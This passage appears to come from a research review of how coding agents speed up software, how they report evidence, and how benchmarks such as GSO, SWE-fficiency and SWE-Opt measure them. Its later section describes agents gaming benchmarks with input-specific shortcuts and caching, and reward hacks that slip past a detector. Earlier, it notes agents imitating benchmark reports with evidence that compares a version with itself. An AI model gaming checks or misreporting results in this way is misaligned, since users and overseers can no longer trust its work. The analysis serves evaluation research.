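When the code became faster, the signal expected from the agent's explanation appeared in 28 of 32 cases. In half of those 28, it appeared only in the processor's counters, mainly as a lower instruction count. This is weak evidence that the explanation was right, because almost any speed-up reduces the number of instructions. Among the faster changes, the count fell for 88% of the reasons that the pull requests gave and for 77% of reasons that they did not give. Kernel signals distinguished stated from unstated reasons better, at 49% and 29%, though still far from perfectly.

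After Copilot changed mlflow, a tool for machine-learning projects, the program's behavior closely matched the pull request's description. According to the pull request, the program would transfer files in chunks. Read requests fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and the running time fell by 18%.

Copilot's change to another project, iPhotron, also reduced the running time, from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but not for the reason given in the pull request. The program was supposed to load items on demand instead of all at once, yet it made 3.5 times as many requests to the kernel and read 2.5 times as much data. It also used 32% more processor time, spread over 32 threads instead of 19. This version might well be slower than the old one on a computer with no idle processor cores.

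A result can depend heavily on the test program, as a second iPhotron change, by Jules, shows. The change made the project use ready-made thumbnail images, and the running time rose from 0.90 to 10.19 seconds. The thumbnail folder in the test contained 500 unrelated files, and requests to list a folder's contents rose from 294 to 12,294. The slowdown would presumably be much smaller with few other files in the folder.

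The 22 slower changes make up 27% of the sample, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often agents' attempts to speed up code slow it down in practice. One project accounts for 15 of the 82 changes. In 42 cases, the new version produced different output from the old one, so the two versions were not always doing the same work. Sehgal and colleagues also did not separate merged pull requests from rejected ones, so some of the slower changes may never have reached a project's users.

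### Do people provide better evidence?

In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, matched by week of submission up to June 2026. They relied on the information reported in each pull request and did not run the code.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
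| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Reported some evidence of better performance | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Main evidence was a benchmark* | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Main evidence was reasoning about the code* | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Gave at least one performance figure* | 50.9% | 52.4% |

(*Among pull requests that reported evidence.)

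Agents caught up with people in relying on benchmarks within a year, which the overall figures don't show. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of the agents' pull requests with evidence relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 49.4% of people's. A year later, the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%. A smaller study by the same group, based on data up to August 2025, found that agents reported evidence much less often than people (45.7% against 63.6%), so that result no longer describes current practice.

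More benchmarks in the descriptions don't necessarily mean better measurements. Peng, Calvo and colleagues point out that agents may have learned to imitate the form of human benchmark reports, including plausible results. The measurement for the Blender add-on, for example, looked like evidence but compared a version with itself.

Sehgal and colleagues found benchmarks in only 16.5% of the agents' pull requests they examined, compared with 46.1% for Peng, Calvo and colleagues. The gap is partly due to different definitions. Peng, Calvo and colleagues counted a test with before-and-after timings as a benchmark, whereas Sehgal and colleagues counted tests separately and found them in another 26% of pull requests. Sehgal and colleagues also included pull requests with no evidence in the total. Doing the same would lower the 46.1% figure to about 37%.

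It is unclear whether benchmarks or performance tests predict a real improvement. When Sehgal and colleagues re-ran code changes, 8 of the 14 backed by a benchmark were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 backed only by reasoning. Qi and colleagues found the opposite tendency among merged fixes. Only 3 of the 9 fixes whose tests checked performance improved it, compared with 15 of the 21 without such a check. Both samples are too small to settle the question.

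Storing results for reuse usually saves time but uses more memory, and most pull requests from both agents and people failed to mention this drawback. Of 96 pull requests that reported a speed gain from caching or buffering, only 17 also reported higher memory use, and the proportion was nearly the same for both groups.

### Are agents' changes slower than people's?

Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests of all kinds with 953 human ones in five projects. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's, but this gap is not evidence that the agents' code is slower. Once another person had approved a pull request, the rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%. People got approval more often, and they could also merge their own work without it.

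In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

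Code changes made by people also slow software down. Qi and colleagues cite research by Chen and Shang, who found at least one significant performance regression in 19.6% of code changes to the data-processing system Hadoop and 67.4% of those to the Java library RxJava. Selakovic and Pradel examined 98 changes meant to speed up JavaScript code and found that 16% made it slower in at least one JavaScript engine, the software that runs the language.

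These rates can't be compared directly with the 3 of 30 or the 22 of 82, because each study used different projects, tests and thresholds. A fair comparison would require re-running performance changes by agents and people from the same projects under the same conditions. Peng, Hu and colleagues came close to this for bug fixes. They timed agents' and people's solutions to the same problems and found almost no difference on average. But all of these timings come from test machines, and how much a slowdown matters to a live service also depends on how often its users reach the changed code and how much data they have. None of these studies measured either.

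## Can models be led to write faster code?

Models write faster code when they can measure its speed, and asking for efficient code helps much less. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fed measurements back to GPT-5.1 and raised the share of tasks on which the model matched a human expert's speed-up from 19.6% to 39.2% on one benchmark and from 26% to 74% on another. But a model can also reach a measured target without making the program faster for its users. Developers can also generate many candidates and keep the fastest, or train a model on faster programs.

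### Asking for faster code

When Li and colleagues showed older models examples of slow and fast code, the models wrote fewer slow solutions to simple problems, but the examples made almost no difference on problems with demanding inputs.

In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) compared prompts for speeding up real software. They collected 65 changes that had measurably sped up four Java projects, including the messaging system Kafka and the database query engine Presto. They then gave four models the files from before each change and asked for faster versions. Some prompts added a description of the performance problem, the code of the developers' speed benchmark, or both. The models could correct code that failed to compile or broke a test, but they received no measurements of its speed.

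The table shows the average speedup of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions over the original code, where 2 means twice as fast. The averages are geometric means over the 44 tasks for which Gemini or DeepSeek-R1 produced a working solution, and a missing solution counts as 1.

| Project | Developers | No hint | Benchmark code | Problem description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka | 7.27 | 5.96 | 7.81 | 6.14 | 6.49 |
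| Netty | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Presto | 13.42 | 1.56 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.99 |
| RoaringBitmap | 1.92 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.74 |

Either kind of hint helped significantly across all four models, which are now several generations old. The description helped more, and adding the benchmark code to it made no significant difference overall.

Hints could make a large difference in individual tasks. A Presto developer had made one operation about 145,000 times as fast by letting the program skip a slow calculation. Gemini's solution was about 118,000 times as fast when it had both hints, but only 3% faster with one hint or none. In a Kafka task, Gemini achieved a speedup of 8.81 after reading the benchmark code, compared with the developer's 1.28. The developer had split a lock that made threads wait for each other, while Gemini found cases that needed no lock.

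Some attempts made the code slower. DeepSeek-R1's solutions to one task in the networking library Netty ran at 0.34 to 0.80 times the original speed, a slowdown that timing the code once would have revealed.

The comparison somewhat favours the developers, because Yi and colleagues scored each task on the benchmark where the developer's change had helped most.

### A feedback loop, step by step

A feedback loop gives the model the timings that were missing from the Java study. The following example uses the steps of PerfAgent with an invented program and invented timings. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds to produce a report:

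1. **Profile the original code.** The controller, an ordinary program that manages the loop, runs the report repeatedly for 10 seconds and records 100 times a second which function is active. A language model summarizes the result: `parse_date` takes 80 of the 100 milliseconds.
2. **Test the first patch.** The agent stores each date it has read, so that the program need not read the same date twice. The controller rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the change affects. One fails because the new code ignores time zones, so the controller returns the error.
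3. **Measure the second patch.** The agent corrects the mistake and the tests pass. The report now takes 50 milliseconds, and `parse_date` still accounts for 30 of them.
4. **Measure the third patch.** The agent rewrites `parse_date` in a faster language, which cuts the total to 25 milliseconds. The new profile shows that sorting now takes the most time.
5. **Keep the best patch.** The agent changes the sorting, but the total rises to 27 milliseconds. The controller keeps the third patch, which is four times as fast as the original.

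The profile also shows how much optimizing a function could speed up the program. If a function takes a fraction f of the running time, removing it can make the program at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. For `parse_date`, f is 0.8, so the limit is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as fast. Optimizing a function that takes 5% of the time can speed up the program by at most about 5%.

Deng and colleagues found that agents without this help often missed the slowest code, stopped after the first improvement or tested too little. One reason they missed the slowest code is that Python's built-in profiler can't break down the time spent inside compiled code written in languages such as C. PerfAgent uses a profiler that can. On GSO, a benchmark of 102 optimization tasks, its agent changed code in these languages in 48% of tasks, compared with 31% for the open-source agent OpenHands.

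In a NumPy task, PerfAgent's first two patches added shortcuts in Python. Its third used a new routine in C, and the fourth refined that routine, making the operation 5.87 times as fast as the original. The fifth was slightly slower than the fourth, so the controller kept the fourth.

The improvement on GSO is more convincing than the one on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency. GSO times patches on workloads the agent hasn't seen, while the SWE-fficiency sample times the same script the agent used to guide its work. Some of the gain could come from PerfAgent running on different agent software from the OpenHands baseline. PerfAgent also beat the best of five ordinary attempts at a lower cost, so extra attempts don't explain the gain.

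### Agents that benchmark their own fixes

In *PerfBench*, Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan (2025) tested a simpler form of feedback on 81 performance bugs from projects for Microsoft's .NET platform. Their modified version of OpenHands prompted the model to write a speed benchmark, run it before and after the fix, and then run the project's tests. It also shortened the benchmark's output, which could otherwise exceed 10,000 tokens.

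| Model | Ordinary OpenHands | With benchmarking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 81 (1%) | 12 of 81 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 81 (4%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |

These figures probably overstate the value of measuring. A fix counted as a success only if it improved at least one of the agent's own benchmarks, made none worse and passed the project's tests. But an agent given the ordinary instructions was not told to benchmark, so it could fix the bug and still be scored as a failure. The scoring could also be too generous, since any measured improvement counted, even one unrelated to the reported bug.

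Feedback about speed can lead a model to write incorrect code if nothing checks correctness. Qi and colleagues cite research by Waghjale and colleagues in which repeated refinement made programs moderately more efficient but less often correct. PerfAgent's controller guards against this by testing every patch before profiling it. On GSO, builds or tests failed on 53 tasks in the first round and 5 in the fifth.

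### Searching over many candidates

A system can generate several patches and keep the fastest that passes the tests, instead of improving just one. In *GSO*, the 2025 paper that introduced their benchmark, Shetty, Jain and colleagues found that eight attempts of 50 steps each produced better results than one attempt of 400 steps.

More attempts helped less than simple probability would suggest. The best models succeeded on just under 5% of tasks with one attempt. If every attempt at every task had a 5% chance, independently of the others, ten attempts would succeed on

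1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of tasks. The actual figure was below 20%. The models evidently kept failing the same tasks, which more attempts of the same kind can't fix.

Using different models can help more. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten published sets of solutions, mostly from different models. The comparison covered the 411 SWE-fficiency tasks where the expert's speed-up had held on several types of machine. On 354 of them (86%), at least one solution matched or beat the expert's. On the full set of 498 tasks, GPT-5.2 alone beat the expert on 259 (52%).

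Choosing the fastest candidate also favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten patches all take 100 milliseconds, but each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The fastest of the ten timings will be about 95 milliseconds on average, so the winner will seem about 5% faster than it is. Timing the winner in fresh runs removes this bias.

### Training on faster code

Training can make a model more likely to write fast code at the first attempt. One method trains the model on pairs of slow and fast programs. *DeepPERF* (2022) did this for C# and evaluated the model on 50 unfamiliar projects, using unit tests to check correctness and benchmarks to check speed. According to Qi and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues later assembled 77,000 pairs of C++ programs from programming competitions.

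A model can learn to write faster code from such pairs only if the second program is in fact faster. In the benchmarks Le and colleagues examined, the supposedly faster solution was measurably faster in only 6.1% of tasks. Anyone who trains on similar pairs should first time both programs on demanding inputs.

The other method is reinforcement learning with a reward for measured speed. The reward must also depend on correctness, or a function that does nothing would score highly. A simple version would give 0 points to a program that fails any test. A program that passes them all would score the reference solution's running time divided by its own, so one that takes half as long as the reference would earn 2 points.

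Neither kind of training tells a model where a particular project spends its time, so a trained model may still need a profile.

### Benchmarks based on real projects

Four benchmarks test whether agents can speed up existing projects as much as human experts did:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102, from 10 projects | a script showing the workload | share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed-up |
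| SWE-Perf | 140, from 9 projects | the project and existing tests related to its speed | reduction in the tests' running time |
| SWE-fficiency | 498, from 9 projects | a script showing the workload | the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's |
| SWE-Opt | 102, from 3 projects | a description of the task | changes in running time and memory |

All four also check that the code still works.

Scores on GSO have risen quickly. At its launch in May 2025, the best model, from the Claude 4 family, scored below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update. In the latest results listed by AIMS Lab's *GSO*, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%. The list does not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.1 scored 39.2% with PerfAgent, almost as high as GPT-5.5, so better feedback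 can improve scores about as much as moving up several model versions.

SWE-fficiency's score is easy to misread. For each task, let r be the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's. The benchmark combines the ratios for all N tasks with a harmonic mean:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

A failed patch counts as no change. If the expert made the code 1,000 times as fast, a failure therefore gives r = 0.001. An agent that matched the expert on the other 497 tasks would score

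498 / (497 + 1,000) ≈ 0.33.

The published results show the same effect. These are five of the eight models that Chen and colleagues compared, using data up to 30 April 2026:

| Model | Official score | Median ratio | Tasks where the agent beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 of 498 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 of 498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 |
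| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 of 498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 of 498 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.225, although it nearly matched the expert's speed-up on the median task. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for each failure, six of the eight models changed rank and Claude Opus 4.6 took first place. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a higher official score of 0.348, which MiniMax reported for its M3 model by June 2026.

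SWE-Perf is the least reliable of the four. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the median expert patch reduced running time by only 0.03%, so agents often had little to match. LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* page lists only one score, 0.031 for MiniMax M2.1, which MiniMax reported.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 on SWE-Opt

SWE-Opt, from Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, seems to show a much larger gap between models and experts. GPT-5.2's patches had an average speed of 0.69 times the original, a net slowdown, while the experts' averaged 15.48 times. Each average covers only tasks with a measurable change:

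| Source of the patch | Tasks with a measurable change in running time | Average speed relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 3.9% | 0.69× |
| GPT-5.2, coding agent | 14.7% | 1.18× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, coding agent | 17.6% | 1.29× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, coding agent | 14.7% | 25.29× |
| Human experts | 93.1% | 15.48× |

The 0.69 comes from only four tasks, in a test where GPT-5.2 received the relevant files and wrote one patch without running anything. GPT-5.2 produced a small average gain when it worked as a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was higher than the experts', but Sarıkayak and colleagues attribute that to a few extreme cases. The share of tasks with a measurable change is more informative than the average. However, the experts had an advantage because the benchmark consists of optimizations that projects had already accepted.

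GPT-5.2 beat the expert on just over half of SWE-fficiency's tasks but made a measurable difference on only 15% of SWE-Opt's. One likely reason for the gap is that SWE-fficiency gives the agent a script it can time, while SWE-Opt hides its speed tests. The benchmarks also used different agent software, and SWE-Opt stopped each agent after 50 steps.

Finding the slow code is even harder when a system has many separate services. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) introduces 65 tasks in which researchers deliberately slowed down such systems. The best of nine combinations of agent and model scored 42 out of 100, and many unsuccessful patches worked correctly but had no measurable effect on the whole system.

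### When the measured target misleads

Suppose an agent must speed up a function that adds up the sales in a file. The benchmark calls it 100 times with the same file, and each call takes 2 seconds. The agent stores the results:

```python
totals = {}

def total_sales(path):
    if path not in totals:
        totals[path] = add_up(path)
    return totals[path]
```

The benchmark now takes 2 seconds instead of 200, so the code appears to be 100 times as fast. But someone who opens each file once still waits 2 seconds. The function also gives the wrong answer if the file changes between two calls.

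Agents do take such shortcuts. Shetty and colleagues found that o4-mini made trivial changes in 30% of its attempts, including adding special cases for the test's inputs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also attributes some large speed-ups to shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark.

Telling a model not to cheat is the weakest safeguard. GSO's prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, includes an instruction not to optimize for just the specific inputs in the script. GSO also times patches on hidden workloads, and since November 2025 it has used a detector that compares each patch with the expert's solution and the tests. Requiring 95% of the expert's speed-up filters out many crude tricks, but *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about the detector, reports that 1% to 5% still get through. For the sales function, timing each call with a new file would expose the shortcut.

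Hidden workloads may not reveal changes in behaviour if the tests check only common cases. Of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, 14 changed the program's behaviour on untested inputs. Running the old and new code on extra inputs and comparing the output can catch such changes. A suitable test for the sales function would edit the file between two calls.

A real speed-up can also disappear with other data or on another computer. SWE-Opt therefore times each patch with several input sizes and options, and counts only changes in speed that clearly exceed the random variation. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches made an operation about 100 times as fast with large inputs, but the gain was much smaller with small ones.

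To test the effect of hardware, Chen and colleagues ran the experts' own patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine:

| Benchmark | Faster than the original in every run | Met the benchmark's own standard in every run |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 |

SWE-Perf did worst because its typical speed-up was so small, even though its timings varied less than those of the other two. A benchmark designer can avoid this by choosing workloads that the expert's patch speeds up by a large amount, and by confirming the speed-up on more than one machine.

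Timing alone also doesn't show how much memory the stored results take up. In the sales function, `totals` grows with every new file. SWE-Opt measures both peak and average memory use during a run, which can reveal when a program saves time by using more memory.
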